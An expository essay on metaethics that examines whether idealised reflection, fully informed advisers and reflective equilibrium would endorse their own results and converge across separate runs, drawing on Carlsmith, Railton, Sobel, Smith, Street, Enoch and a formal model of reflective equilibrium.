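# Whether idealised reflection would endorse its own results, and whether separate reflections would endorse one another's

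## Idealised values and the questions they raise

Many philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person depends on what that person would value after ideal reflection, with better information, more time and fewer confusions than anyone actually has. The idea belongs to metaethics, which studies what value is and how people could know about it. Anyone who accepts this view has to consider whether the person who began the reflection could accept its result, and whether several separate reflections would come to agree.

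In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith describes a man called Giovanni whose moral opinions are inconsistent. Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away. He also sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. His present values therefore do not settle whether he may buy the suit, and it is natural to ask what he would think after reflection. Carlsmith stipulates that if Giovanni had to give up one opinion, he would give up the claim that the cases are alike. But if he met the distant child, or thought for another year, he might instead decide that buying the suit is wrong.

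### The idealised-preference view

On the idealised-preference view, something is valuable for an agent because the agent would value it after a suitable idealisation. Carlsmith calls this view "idealizing subjectivism" and has treated it as roughly his best guess, while doubting much of what people hope to get from it. The idealisation procedure is the specified change that turns actual values into idealised ones. It might involve giving the agent full information, acquainting them vividly with the facts, removing inconsistencies, or holding a very long argument among people with different outlooks. Versions of the view also differ over whether the attitudes that count after idealisation are judgments, desires, commitments or plans.

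The word "because" is essential to the definition. If value were a fact about the world and every fully informed person recognised it, such people would value exactly the things that are valuable, but they would do so because those things were already valuable. On the idealised-preference view, the idealised attitude explains why the things are valuable.

The view appeals to people who want to allow for mistakes about value but doubt that value exists independently of minds. Three more of Carlsmith's characters illustrate such mistakes. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no consciousness. Denny knows that $10,000 given to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation, yet he leans towards buying a grand piano; he would choose the charity if he pictured those lives more vividly. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer and wishes she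 did not have it. On this view, all three can be wrong about what is valuable for them, even though the standard they fail to meet is still in some sense their own.

Only Alfred, however, makes a simple mistake of fact. Denny has the relevant figures, and Harriet has two desires that oppose each other. An idealisation procedure that corrects Denny and Harriet has to favour one part of a person over another, and its defenders need to explain why vivid imagination, or a desire about one's desires, should have more authority. Many people also find it hard to accept the view's implication that an agent with perfectly coherent values who aimed to maximise suffering would be making no mistake relative to those values.

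### Reflective equilibrium as evidence and as source

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person has adjusted particular judgments and general principles until they fit together, and also the method of reaching that state. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) credits the method to Nelson Goodman and the name to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from existing commitments, tries to systematise them under a few principles, and revises commitments or principles where they clash. In a narrow equilibrium, as Carl Knight explains in his encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, the principles match the initial judgments with only minor repairs. Giovanni might get there by adopting the principle that people owe rescue only to those in front of them. To reach a wide equilibrium, which Rawls and Norman Daniels favoured, a person also considers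 rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from psychology, economics and other fields, and may revise any initial judgment. Giovanni would have to ask whether distance matters in itself or whether a nearby child is merely easier to picture. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points", and he doubted that anyone could complete the full survey of principles and arguments.

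Philosophers disagree about what such an equilibrium would show. David Brink and, more tentatively, Daniels treat it as evidence of objective moral truth, in which case a careful person can reach equilibrium and still be wrong. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that the evidence may be poor, because someone could begin with the considered judgment that killing at random is morally required. An adherent of the idealised-preference view can instead say that the equilibrium makes things valuable, so that helping distant children is valuable for Giovanni because his equilibrium favours it. Rawls set aside the question of objective truth and described the study of reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology".

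Whether equilibrium is evidence about value or the source of it affects how a philosopher can defend the details of the method. Every version needs a rule for weighing a principle's simplicity against its fit with intuition. A philosopher who treats equilibrium as evidence can ask which rule tends to lead to the truth. Carlsmith points out that a philosopher who thinks equilibrium constitutes value cannot ask this, because there is no right answer until the procedure produces one, and that choosing the rule an idealised person would choose is circular. The choice also affects the force of the old objection that people who start from different judgments may reach conflicting equilibria. Such a conflict suggests that someone has gone wrong if equilibrium is evidence, but if it constitutes value, each equilibrium may be correct for the person who holds it.

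### Approval by the end state, by the starting self and across runs

A few terms help distinguish these possibilities. A run is one complete course of reflection from a given starting point, without contact with other runs. The starting self is the person or society before the reflection begins. The end state is the set of values held when the run has finished or settled, where settling means only that the values have stopped changing. Runs converge if they reach the same or nearly the same end state. Reflection is path-dependent if the end state depends on the order or accidents of the reflection, even from the same starting point.

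Giovanni's idealised reflection might turn out differently in two runs. In run 1, he decides that distance matters morally, rescues people he meets and spends the rest of his money on his own projects. In run 2, he decides that distance does not matter and gives most of his income to save children abroad. The question "Would Giovanni endorse the result of his reflection?" could then mean any of the following.

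The question could be whether Giovanni, at the end of a run, approves of the process that produced his final values, judging by those values. This is a weak test, and Carlsmith writes that "Self-ratification is too cheap". A man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may be grateful for the brainwashing, because it led him to pursue what he now thinks matters.

The question could be whether the starting self, Giovanni as he is today, would accept the result if shown it and what led to it. Carlsmith insists that he is free to refuse, since he is not obliged to adopt values just because he would come to hold them under certain conditions. But it is awkward to let the starting self decide, because the reflection was supposed to correct its errors. If today's Giovanni could veto every unwelcome conclusion, he could not learn anything from reflection that he did not already like.

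Or the question could be whether Giovanni at the end of run 1 thinks that the end state of run 2, or the world it would create, is good.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The brainwashed man approves of his end state, but his starting self would be appalled by it. Today's Giovanni might find both runs persuasive as he followed them, even though the man at the end of run 2 regards run 1 as an excuse for selfishness. All of Giovanni's runs might also converge on a conclusion he now finds repellent.

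To describe approval across runs, let o_j be the outcome that the person or society at the end of run j would bring about, and let U_i(o_j) be the worth of that outcome by the values of run i. The four figures below are invented for two runs in Giovanni's case. Each row has its own scale, on which 1 is the worth of that run's own outcome and 0 is the worth of a world containing nothing good by that run's values.

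| | o_1: Giovanni helps only people near him | o_2: Giovanni gives most of his income to distant children |
|---|---|---|
| By the values of run 1 | U_1(o_1) = 1 | U_1(o_2) = 0.9 |
| By the values of run 2 | U_2(o_1) = 0.2 | U_2(o_2) = 1 |

Whether each run approves of the other's outcome depends on the two off-diagonal entries, U_1(o_2) and U_2(o_1), which need not match. By run 1's values, giving to distant children is generous and sacrifices only some private projects, while by run 2's values, keeping the money leaves children to die. We can compare entries along a row but not down a column, because nothing yet puts the two scales in common units. The table also has no row for the starting self. Giovanni's present opinions conflict, so there may be no definite number for how much he values either outcome now.

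Runs can fail to converge and still approve of each other, as they would if both off-diagonal entries were 0.9. Nearly converging does not ensure approval, however. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to aim at the same good future, compares two theories of wellbeing, one on which only pleasant experience counts and one on which the satisfaction of preferences counts. People who hold these theories agree today that physical health is valuable, because it serves both. Given enough power to optimise, the first group might create something like undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, and the second group would think most of the possible value had been lost. Even identical doctrines can produce low entries. For example, two egoists who each conclude that only their own pleasure matters gain nothing from each other's success.

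### What isolation keeps out

Runs are defined as having no contact with one another. This condition is meant to exclude pressure to conform, manipulation, and rivalry that rewards whatever beliefs help a group to win, because these influences have little to do with the merits of a view. They can change what people believe as well as what they do. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president reported a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Isolation also makes agreement more informative. When two groups have argued for centuries, their agreement may show only that one was more persuasive or more powerful. Agreement between groups that never met needs another explanation, such as a shared starting point, a shared psychology or a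 truth that both discovered.

But people also learn from the conversations in which they manipulate each other. Outsiders have had different experiences and notice different errors. A community with poor standards of evidence would ordinarily face criticism from better informed neighbours, or lose ground to them, but in isolation it can settle on its mistakes with complete confidence. Alice Baderin has a similar worry about philosophers, whose judgments about particular cases are no longer independent of their theories. As Knight describes it, she proposes that they test their principles against the public's judgments instead. A solitary thinker can invent critics, but only ones the thinker is able to imagine. For a society, the condition of isolation is weaker than it looks, because it removes pressure from other societies but not any pressure that members put on one another.

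### What three metaethical views predict

Whether it is a problem that separate reflections disagree depends on what value is. In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, Carlsmith compares an idealised-preference view with two forms of realism, on which value does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Under internalist realism, anyone who fully understood the world would see what is valuable and be moved by it. Under externalist realism, a person who reflects ideally may never find out what is valuable, or may find out and not care. The three views differ about an imaginary machine that wants only paperclips. Under the idealised-preference view, it should make paperclips and would still want to after reflection. Under internalist realism, it should promote something else, perhaps the flourishing of living things, and would want to after reflection. Under externalist realism, it should promote flourishing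 but would still want paperclips after reflection.

| View | Where ideal reflection leads | What divergence between runs suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised-preference view | To what is valuable for that agent, by definition | Possibly no error by anyone |
| Internalist realism | To the truth about value, for every agent | At least one run fell short of the ideal |
| Externalist realism | Possibly away from the truth | At least one end state is mistaken, and perhaps all are |

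Internalist realists have trouble explaining how knowing a fact could change the motives of any mind, regardless of what it cared about before. Externalist realists, Carlsmith suggests, have to allow that the highest good might be something that appeals to no human being, such as producing helium. Richard Chappell replies in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021) that basic truths about value are not contingent, so they could not really have been different, and that it is unclear in what deep sense a mistaken theory of value is "possible". His reply limits what the truth could be, but it does not show that a person who reflects well will find it. On the externalist view, people's reflections could converge perfectly and still be mistaken.

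Realists need not treat every difference as an error. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* includes the possibility that most intelligent beings come to share certain moral values while keeping other, idiosyncratic ones. T. M. Scanlon, whom Knight cites, holds that two conflicting equilibria might be equally justified. Realists can most safely infer error from divergence when two end states make incompatible claims about the same thing, such as whether Giovanni wrongs the distant child by buying the suit.

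The idealised-preference view is also compatible with convergence, provided that the idealised attitudes explain the value, so finding that all runs agree would not decide between it and realism. The view does not predict agreement, either. Dai distinguishes a case in which each person's reflection converges, so that people can reasonably call the result their real values, from a case in which the result depends on the order of the arguments or on whether the person drank coffee beforehand. Disagreement between two people is not a problem for the view, because it makes value relative to each person. Divergence among one person's own runs is more serious. If coffee determines whether Giovanni ends up with the values of run 1 or run 2, he has made no mistake in either, and there may be no single answer to what is valuable for him. Carlsmith, replying to Dai, calls the extent of such divergence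 an empirical question and guesses that individual reflection is fairly sensitive to where it starts.

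## The fully informed adviser

Carlsmith guesses that reflection is sensitive to where it starts. This leaves open whether one person, starting from one place, would always reach the same result. Philosophers have studied this question most closely for the seemingly modest idealisation procedure of giving a person all the relevant facts and changing nothing else. The informed version of the person, which is the end state of a run, then advises the actual person, who is the starting self. Since the 1980s several philosophers have argued that the facts do not determine a single adviser, or that the actual person would have little reason to listen to one.

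### Four accounts, from Firth to Lewis

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposes that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. Such an observer knows every non-ethical fact, can vividly picture all of them at once, has no personal stake or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Because this requires every ideal observer to approve, an act would be neither right nor wrong if two of them reacted to it in opposite ways. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two people could have every trait on Firth's list and still react differently.

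Brandt's account, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), gives each person a separate standard. He calls a thing good if it is rational to desire, and a desire rational if the person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person draws on the science of the day, publicly available evidence and logic, and repeatedly and vividly pictures each piece of information that would have a specific effect on his desires. Brandt excluded moral opinions from the process because he distrusted them as evidence. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him in childhood would go over the facts about how seldom dogs bite. Brandt would have to count the fear as irrational if it faded and rational if it survived, however odd it looked. Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), objected that Brandt's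 limit on the facts makes a person's good depend on the state of science in that person's lifetime.

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, set no such limit. He imagined giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and flawless judgment about means to ends. What is good for A depends on what this idealised version, A+, would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition. Railton did not ask what A+ wants for himself, because becoming ideal changes a person's needs. A+ has no use for more information, for example, but might well want A to seek some.

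Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear liquids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but happens to want clear liquids and drinks them. Tad recovers while Lonnie stays listless. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants matched his interests better, and he takes the fact that interests can explain such differences as a reason to believe that they are real.

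Railton departs from the idealised-preference view, as Carlsmith defines it, on what makes something good for a person. He says clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, circumstances, existing tastes and capacity to acquire new ones. These facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear liquids, and not the reverse. The adviser is therefore something like an ideal instrument for detecting Lonnie's interests. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), Xuanpu Zhuang doubts that the analysis can achieve all its goals, including building value out of natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinions.

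David Lewis gave a more schematic definition in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing to be desiring to desire, so an addict who wants a drug but wishes he did not want it does not value it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing. David Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this requires an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Lewis also asked who "we" are. If "we" means all of humanity, values in his sense exist only where people's dispositions match. If it means only the speaker and people like the speaker, different groups can have different values.

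### Whether the facts determine one adviser

Railton saw that his description of A+ might not fix a definite set of wants. If A+ found several ways of life equally appealing, A's good would be plural, which Railton thought harmless. It would be more serious if the description left the wants of A+ entirely open. Railton replied that people who come to share beliefs tend to come to share desires, so a complete set of beliefs, "at least, given a choice of language", might fix the desires too. He also observed that people can say fairly definitely how a small change of belief would alter someone's desires, and that many small changes can add up to a large one. This helps only if the order of the changes does not affect the final desires. Railton called each of these conditions a big "if", and his critics later denied both.

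Velleman's objection applies to the choice of language. The same fact can be put in different vocabularies or pictured in different ways, and versions that are equally accurate and vivid can move a person differently. Denny, who was choosing between a grand piano and a malaria charity, could picture the few children whose lives his $10,000 would probably save. He could also picture, just as accurately, a large district where the number of deaths falls by an amount too small to notice. Picturing the children would probably lead him to choose the charity, and picturing the district might lead him to choose the piano. Either picture satisfies an instruction to imagine the facts vividly, and if he uses both, someone still has to decide how often and in what order. A defender could say that Denny's good is indeterminate whenever the pictures lead to different choices, but idealisation was supposed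 to settle cases like his.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable. An adviser has to compare the lives a person might lead, and some of what matters about a life is hard to learn from a description. John Stuart Mill made the same assumption when he said that only people acquainted with two pleasures could judge between them. So the adviser needs first-hand experience of many lives, and Sobel considered two ways she might get it.

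In the serial model, the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, so her memories change how she experiences the later ones. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. After many kisses, nobody can experience one as someone who has never kissed anyone would. The problem also affects whole lives. Suppose one life is that of a nun who entered a convent at sixteen and never wondered about the world outside. An adviser who has already been a touring actor cannot learn what that life is like by living in the convent, because she will remember the theatre. She would have learned something different about both lives if she had been the nun first, so the order of the changes matters, contrary to what Railton needed.

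The amnesia model removes this interference. The adviser lives each life with no memory of the others, and all the memories return together after the last one. She must then judge the lives from a single point of view. Prayer mattered to her as the nun and applause mattered to her as the actor, but she now has a temperament of her own, which affects how each memory strikes her. She can remember being moved by prayer without being moved by it now. She could instead record a judgment during each life and combine the judgments afterwards, but they may conflict. The rankings below are invented, for an adviser who has lived three lives.

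| Ranking made while living as | Best life | Middle | Worst life |
|---|---|---|---|
| a nun | nun | actor | farmer |
| an actor | actor | farmer | nun |
| a farmer | farmer | nun | actor |

Two of the three rankings put the nun's life above the actor's, two put the actor's above the farmer's, and two put the farmer's above the nun's, so majority rule produces a circle. In a 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs and using points to break ties and circles. If a life earns two points for each first place and one for each second, all three lives score three. Railton could accept that result and call them equally good. But a different scheme, such as one that gave more weight to judgments made late in life, could produce a winner, and the facts about the three lives do not determine which scheme is right.

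In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and replies that it assumes an adviser who never makes a mistake. People make rough comparisons between careers and between marriages every day, and an adviser could do the same with far more knowledge. Mark Murphy (1999) similarly suggests that a theory requiring less information might escape the objection. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 dissertation Gwern discusses, denies that the adviser has to take up a life's own viewpoint, since she could know enough facts about the life to assess it from outside. One reader of Gwern's essay offers an easy comparison between Alice, who spends her only day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his only day being beaten up by angry baboons. We can tell which day is better without living both.

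These replies save many ordinary comparisons, but they suit Railton better than the idealised-preference view. On Railton's account, the adviser can misjudge Lonnie's interests, because facts about Lonnie settle what they are. On the idealised-preference view, the adviser's verdict is what makes a life good, so it makes no sense to call a rough verdict nearly right. Another reader suggests that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, the two lives are incomparable for that person. This fits the idealised-preference view more closely. It accepts that there are several advisers and gives definite answers only where they agree.

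### Why the actual person should listen

Even a single adviser would need some authority over the person advised. Loeb explains why an informed version of oneself seems a good candidate. People like to think that their good depends on something in themselves, and if it had no connection with their motives, they could ask why they should care about it. Someone who rejects the connection can say that people just happen to desire their own good, but that leaves it puzzling why they do. Robert Noggle makes the related point in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that the ends used to judge how well a person's life has gone must not be completely alien to that person's own ends.

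The informed adviser may be alien in this way. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), starts from the common thought that people could choose well if they had a bird's-eye view of their possible lives. She doubts that someone with such a view would still speak for the person who lacks it. A timid man might have to grow bold before he could imagine a dangerous life accurately. His adviser's preferences would then reflect the boldness as well as the information, and the timid man may not want to be bold or see why a bold man's preferences should govern his life. Carlsmith takes the thought further by imagining an adviser with a brain the size of a galaxy. Sobel argued in 1994, in a passage Murphy quotes, that the limits full information removes help to shape people's capacity to value things as they do.

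In the same paper, Sobel worried that the adviser might think the actual person better off dead. Many people believe their lives would no longer be worth living if severe brain damage took away most of their mental abilities. An adviser who has experienced every possible life might see an ordinary healthy life the same way, as a pitiful remnant of what she has now. If her wishes determine what is good for the actual person, death would be good for a healthy person who enjoys life. Gwern dismisses this worry because it attributes human disgust to an ideal judge. But the adviser in these accounts is an idealised version of a human being, so their defenders need a reason to expect that the disgust would disappear while the rest of the person's psychology remained.

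Railton's formula appears to answer the worry, because it concerns what A+ would want to want if he had to live as A, not whether he would exchange his own life for A's. In A's position, the superior life is not available.

However, changing the question does not guarantee a kinder answer. People answer a question of the same form when they write instructions for their medical care in case they end up in a severely damaged state, and many ask their doctors to let them die. They judge the damaged life by their present standards, and A+ might likewise judge A's life by his own. If A+ were told to use A's standards instead, he could not condemn a life that A enjoys, but he could use his knowledge only to find better means to what A already wants. That is enough for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and has chosen the wrong drink, but it does not help Harriet, who has a sadistic desire and wishes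 she did not.

Railton admitted in a footnote that A+ might find it psychologically impossible to set his own desires aside. He compared this to how asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences, and thought it called for caution and a theory of the disturbance. This has some force as a reply to Sobel, because on Railton's view the adviser's contempt could be a distorted reading of interests that A does have. But someone could recognise the distortion only with evidence about A's interests apart from what A+ says. Lonnie's recovery would provide such evidence about drinks, but it is harder to say what would provide it about whether a quiet life is worth living.

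In 2009 Sobel, who was by then defending informed desires against other critics, was less troubled by alienation. He pointed out that visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and that it would be odd to refuse their advice because desires formed on local knowledge seemed threateningly alien. But the visitors he describes ask people they expect to be relevantly similar to themselves, and Rosati objects that the fully informed adviser may not be relevantly similar to the person being advised.

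### Whether all rational people would want the same things

Michael Smith claimed that agreement would extend from one person's advisers to everyone's. In his part of the 1989 symposium, he set out three plausible claims that seem inconsistent: moral judgments express beliefs, making a moral judgment necessarily involves having some motive to act, and motives consist of desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he tried to reconcile them by treating a judgment about what one has reason to do as a belief about what one would want oneself to do if one were fully rational. He added that people who argue about reasons take themselves to be discussing the same subject, and concluded that there are reasons only if all fully rational people would come to want the same things done in the same circumstances. Smith counted a person's tastes among the circumstances, so he expected fully rational people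 to agree about what someone with given tastes has reason to do, even if they themselves preferred different drinks. He cited moral disputes, such as the one over slavery, that argument had helped to end.

Sobel rejected this expectation in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999). Sharon Street opposed it on different grounds in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people with bizarre values who have made no mistake of fact or logic. One, taken from Allan Gibbard, is a perfectly coherent Caligula whose chief aim is to make others suffer. A more vivid picture of his victims' pain would not reform him, because their pain is what he wants. Demanding more coherence would not help either, since he has one ruling aim, while a decent person has many concerns that conflict. Street accepts that such a man, if he really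 were coherent, would have no reason to stop.

Street also discusses a man invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains in the usual way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Street argues that he seems plainly irrational only while the story is left vague. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical reply, sets out one way she fills it in. At midnight on Monday the man's preferences change, and he bitterly regrets the painful operation he has arranged. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make sure that he suffers on Tuesday. On her other reading, he does not mind the pain even when Tuesday comes, and then it is doubtful whether he is in agony at all. It is not obvious in either case that he has overlooked a truth about what matters.

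Smith can reply that Caligula is not fully rational. He would then have to show that rationality requires more than true beliefs and coherent desires, and that this further requirement is not a moral view under another name. His historical evidence does not show this. The two sides over slavery shared a human psychology and were never isolated from each other, so their eventual agreement is little evidence of what Caligula would do. Still, the eccentrics show at most that facts and logic do not guarantee agreement among all possible minds, which is compatible with close agreement among actual human beings. Railton did not assume that everyone has the same basic interests, but he expected people's interests to be similar to the extent that the people and their situations are. He also allowed that some people might need unappetising things to flourish, and warned against "wishful thinking"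 about this.

Smith accepted that without agreement nobody would have reasons of the kind he was analysing, whereas Street held that each person would still have the reasons that follow from their own values.

### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

All these accounts except Firth's rely on a person's informed desires rather than their actual ones. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies this, and drew a comparison with checking a watch's batteries. Checking them makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would have that reason to check. On the idealised-preference view, a person's attitudes determine what is valuable, so there should be no more reason to improve the person than to improve such a watch.

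Enoch presented this as a dilemma. A theory that lets actual desires determine value is faithful to the idea behind the view, but it gives absurd results, as when someone wants to drink a glass of petrol, believing it is gin. Informed desires give better results, but a philosopher who chooses them for that reason seems to know already which results are good. Enoch also didn't think it was enough to point out that people ordinarily try to learn more before deciding what to want. He thought they do so because they assume, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover. His one concession was that a philosopher who openly proposes to revise the ordinary concept of value can keep the useful part of the practice and give up the assumption. Sobel thinks this concession is significant because it applies to several leading defenders of idealisation.

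Sobel doubts that anyone chose full information to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, so the procedure would be a poor way to rig the outcome. To explain why information matters, he describes a test to find a person's favourite ice cream. The testers might have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They need not know or assume which flavour she likes best, because they are only trying to give her an accurate impression of how each one tastes, and there are facts about how it tastes that are not facts about value. Sobel argues that informed desires have the same justification. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she imagines it. Only a desire based on what Henry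 Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of an option is fully a desire for that option.

A referee for Sobel's paper objected that we naturally assume the taster in the example wanted to enjoy herself all along, in which case she learns from the test only how to do so. Donald Hubin has built a theory on a similar idea. If a person is disappointed by something she thought she wanted for its own sake, that is a sign she never wanted it for its own sake. On his theory, her actual basic desires determine her good, and the informed adviser's only authority comes from knowing how to satisfy them. Sobel answers only that Enoch cannot use this theory, since Enoch thinks a preference for basic desires also needs justification. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it does not refute Hubin's alternative. Enoch renewed his complaint in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

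Sobel's justification covers accurate information about the options and little else. It does not settle Harriet's conflict, since she may have a perfect forecast of her co-worker's failure and still have both desires. It also depends on whether anyone could have such a forecast. The amnesia model was meant to do for lives what cleansing the palate does for flavours, and Sobel argued in 1994 that the model fails. He acknowledges the connection in a footnote, saying that he, Velleman, Rosati and Loeb had all criticised full-information accounts because they could not see how to provide a perfect forecast of every life a person might lead. He writes that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it cannot guarantee such a forecast. He still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of wellbeing available.

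## Reflective equilibrium from different starting points

The fully informed adviser had to know what it is like to live many lives, and critics doubted that one mind could combine that knowledge. Reflective equilibrium requires less, since a person starts with the moral judgments she already has. But the result may depend on which judgments she starts with, or on the order in which she revises them. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly by appealing to what seems plausible. More recently, some have written computer programs that follow explicit rules of reflection and counted how often separate runs agree.

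### The no-convergence objection

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, sorts critics of reflective equilibrium into two groups. Peter Singer (1974), Richard Brandt (1979), and Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) argued that differences between people's starting judgments survive reflection. Daniel Bonevac (2004) and Tristram McPherson (2015) argued that differences can also arise during reflection, even between people who start with the same judgments.

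Starting differences can survive reflection because a person gives up a judgment only when it clashes with something else she accepts. Kelly and McGrath describe a man whose considered judgment is that morality requires killing at random. Rawls called a judgment considered if the person making it is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. Knight points out that these conditions do not limit the content of the judgment, so the man can meet them all. If he also attaches no value to human life and thinks nobody should punish killers, his judgments already fit together, and he is closer to equilibrium than Giovanni, who must give up at least one of his opinions about the suit and the two children.

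Giovanni's case also shows how differences can arise during reflection. His opinions conflict, and the method does not specify which of them he should revise. Bonevac and McPherson argue that the result may therefore depend on the order of the steps, or on a choice between revisions that the method equally permits. Rawls had conceded that "the course of reflection itself" might affect a person's final principles. Knight cites a 2015 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

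Kelly and McGrath assumed for the sake of argument that each person would reach only one equilibrium, and denied only that different people would reach the same one. If their assumption is false, the case for agreement between people is even weaker. Two people who start with identical judgments are in the same position as one person reflecting twice, so if one person can reach different equilibria, two such people can as well.

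### The reply from wide equilibrium

Defenders of the method usually answer that the critics have a narrow equilibrium in mind. In 1979 Norman Daniels argued that disagreement becomes more "tractable" when people also consider background theories. Two people who disagree about justice may find that their dispute rests on a claim about psychology or personal identity, which they can examine separately. In later work, for example, Singer suggests that people recoil from pushing a man off a bridge because their ancestors evolved emotional responses to killing at close quarters. Someone who accepts this explanation has a reason to distrust the response, whichever moral theory she started with.

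Daniels also required that background theories rest partly on judgments other than those they are meant to support. He wanted to prevent circular reasoning, but the requirement also matters for convergence, because if two people each built a theory of human nature from their own moral convictions, their theories would reproduce the original disagreement.

Even so, a background theory changes a person's equilibrium only if it convinces her. The man who believes in random killing could accept all of modern psychology and still keep his judgment. Knight compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose findings are unreasonable even though he seems to follow scientific procedure. The comparison works only if equilibrium is evidence about value rather than the source of value, because the scientist is wrong about something that does not depend on his procedure.

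Folke Tersman defends the method but finds non-convergence the "most troubling" objection to it. He and Scanlon add that a disagreement is itself something to reflect on. If Giovanni learns that an equally careful person has reached a conflicting equilibrium, he should find out where their reasoning diverged and ask whether he would still decide as he did. This is good advice, but it requires contact with the other person. When two reflections run in isolation, neither can take the disagreement into account, so it gives no reason to reopen the conclusions of either. Michael DePaul, who is also sympathetic to the method, expects even wide reflection to end in a small number of significantly different moral views.

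### A formal model of reflection

Testing such expectations requires a more exact description of the method, which Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) give in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. They represent a topic by a fixed pool of sentences, each with its negation, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. An agent's commitments, C, are the sentences it accepts. It may not accept both a sentence and its negation, but it may hold less obvious contradictions, as Giovanni does. Its theory, T, is a set of sentences that serve as principles, and these must be fully consistent. The agent's initial commitments are C0.

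Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

- Account, A(C,T), is the fit between the theory and the commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to entail one, or entails a sentence that the agent has not accepted.
- Systematicity, S(T), is higher when fewer principles entail more sentences.
- Faithfulness, F(C|C0), falls when the agent denies or drops a starting commitment. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

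The overall score is a weighted sum, in which the three weights add up to one:

Z(C,T|C0) = αA·A(C,T) + αS·S(T) + αF·F(C|C0)

The agent first holds its commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. It then holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. It breaks ties at random.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends. But it may not end in the best available state, because the agent revises only one half of its view at a time. They call a state a "full" equilibrium only if it has the highest possible score for the given start and its theory entails all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. They also prove that for every state with the highest possible score, there are starting commitments from which an agent can reach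 it. The rules therefore exclude no such state because of its content, even if that content is repellent.

### Giving up a judgment about a trolley

Freivogel illustrates the model with four sentences drawn from a debate about runaway trolleys:

- s1: A judge must not have an innocent person executed in order to save five hostages from rioters.
- s2: A bystander may switch a trolley to a track where it will kill one workman instead of five.
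- s3: A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
- s4: A person must let five die if the only way to save them is to kill someone else.

The agent starts with three judgments, s1, s2 and s3, which are consistent with each other. The general sentence s4 entails s1, s3 and the negation of s2. The agent could adopt s4 as its theory, or keep its three judgments as separate principles.

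| | s4 as the only principle | s1, s2 and s3 as principles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | 1 | 3 |
| Sentences the theory entails | s1, not-s2, s3, s4 | s1, s2, s3, not-s4 |
| Starting commitments it contradicts | s2 | None |

Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. With these weights the agent chooses s4, because one principle that entails four sentences is much more systematic than three principles that do the same. It then reconsiders its commitments. Keeping s2 would be faithful to its initial commitments but would contradict its theory, and account has more than five times the weight of faithfulness. The agent therefore replaces s2 with its negation and accepts s4 as well. After that, neither step changes anything, and the agent is in full equilibrium. An agent that gave systematicity less weight might have kept all three judgments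 as separate principles.

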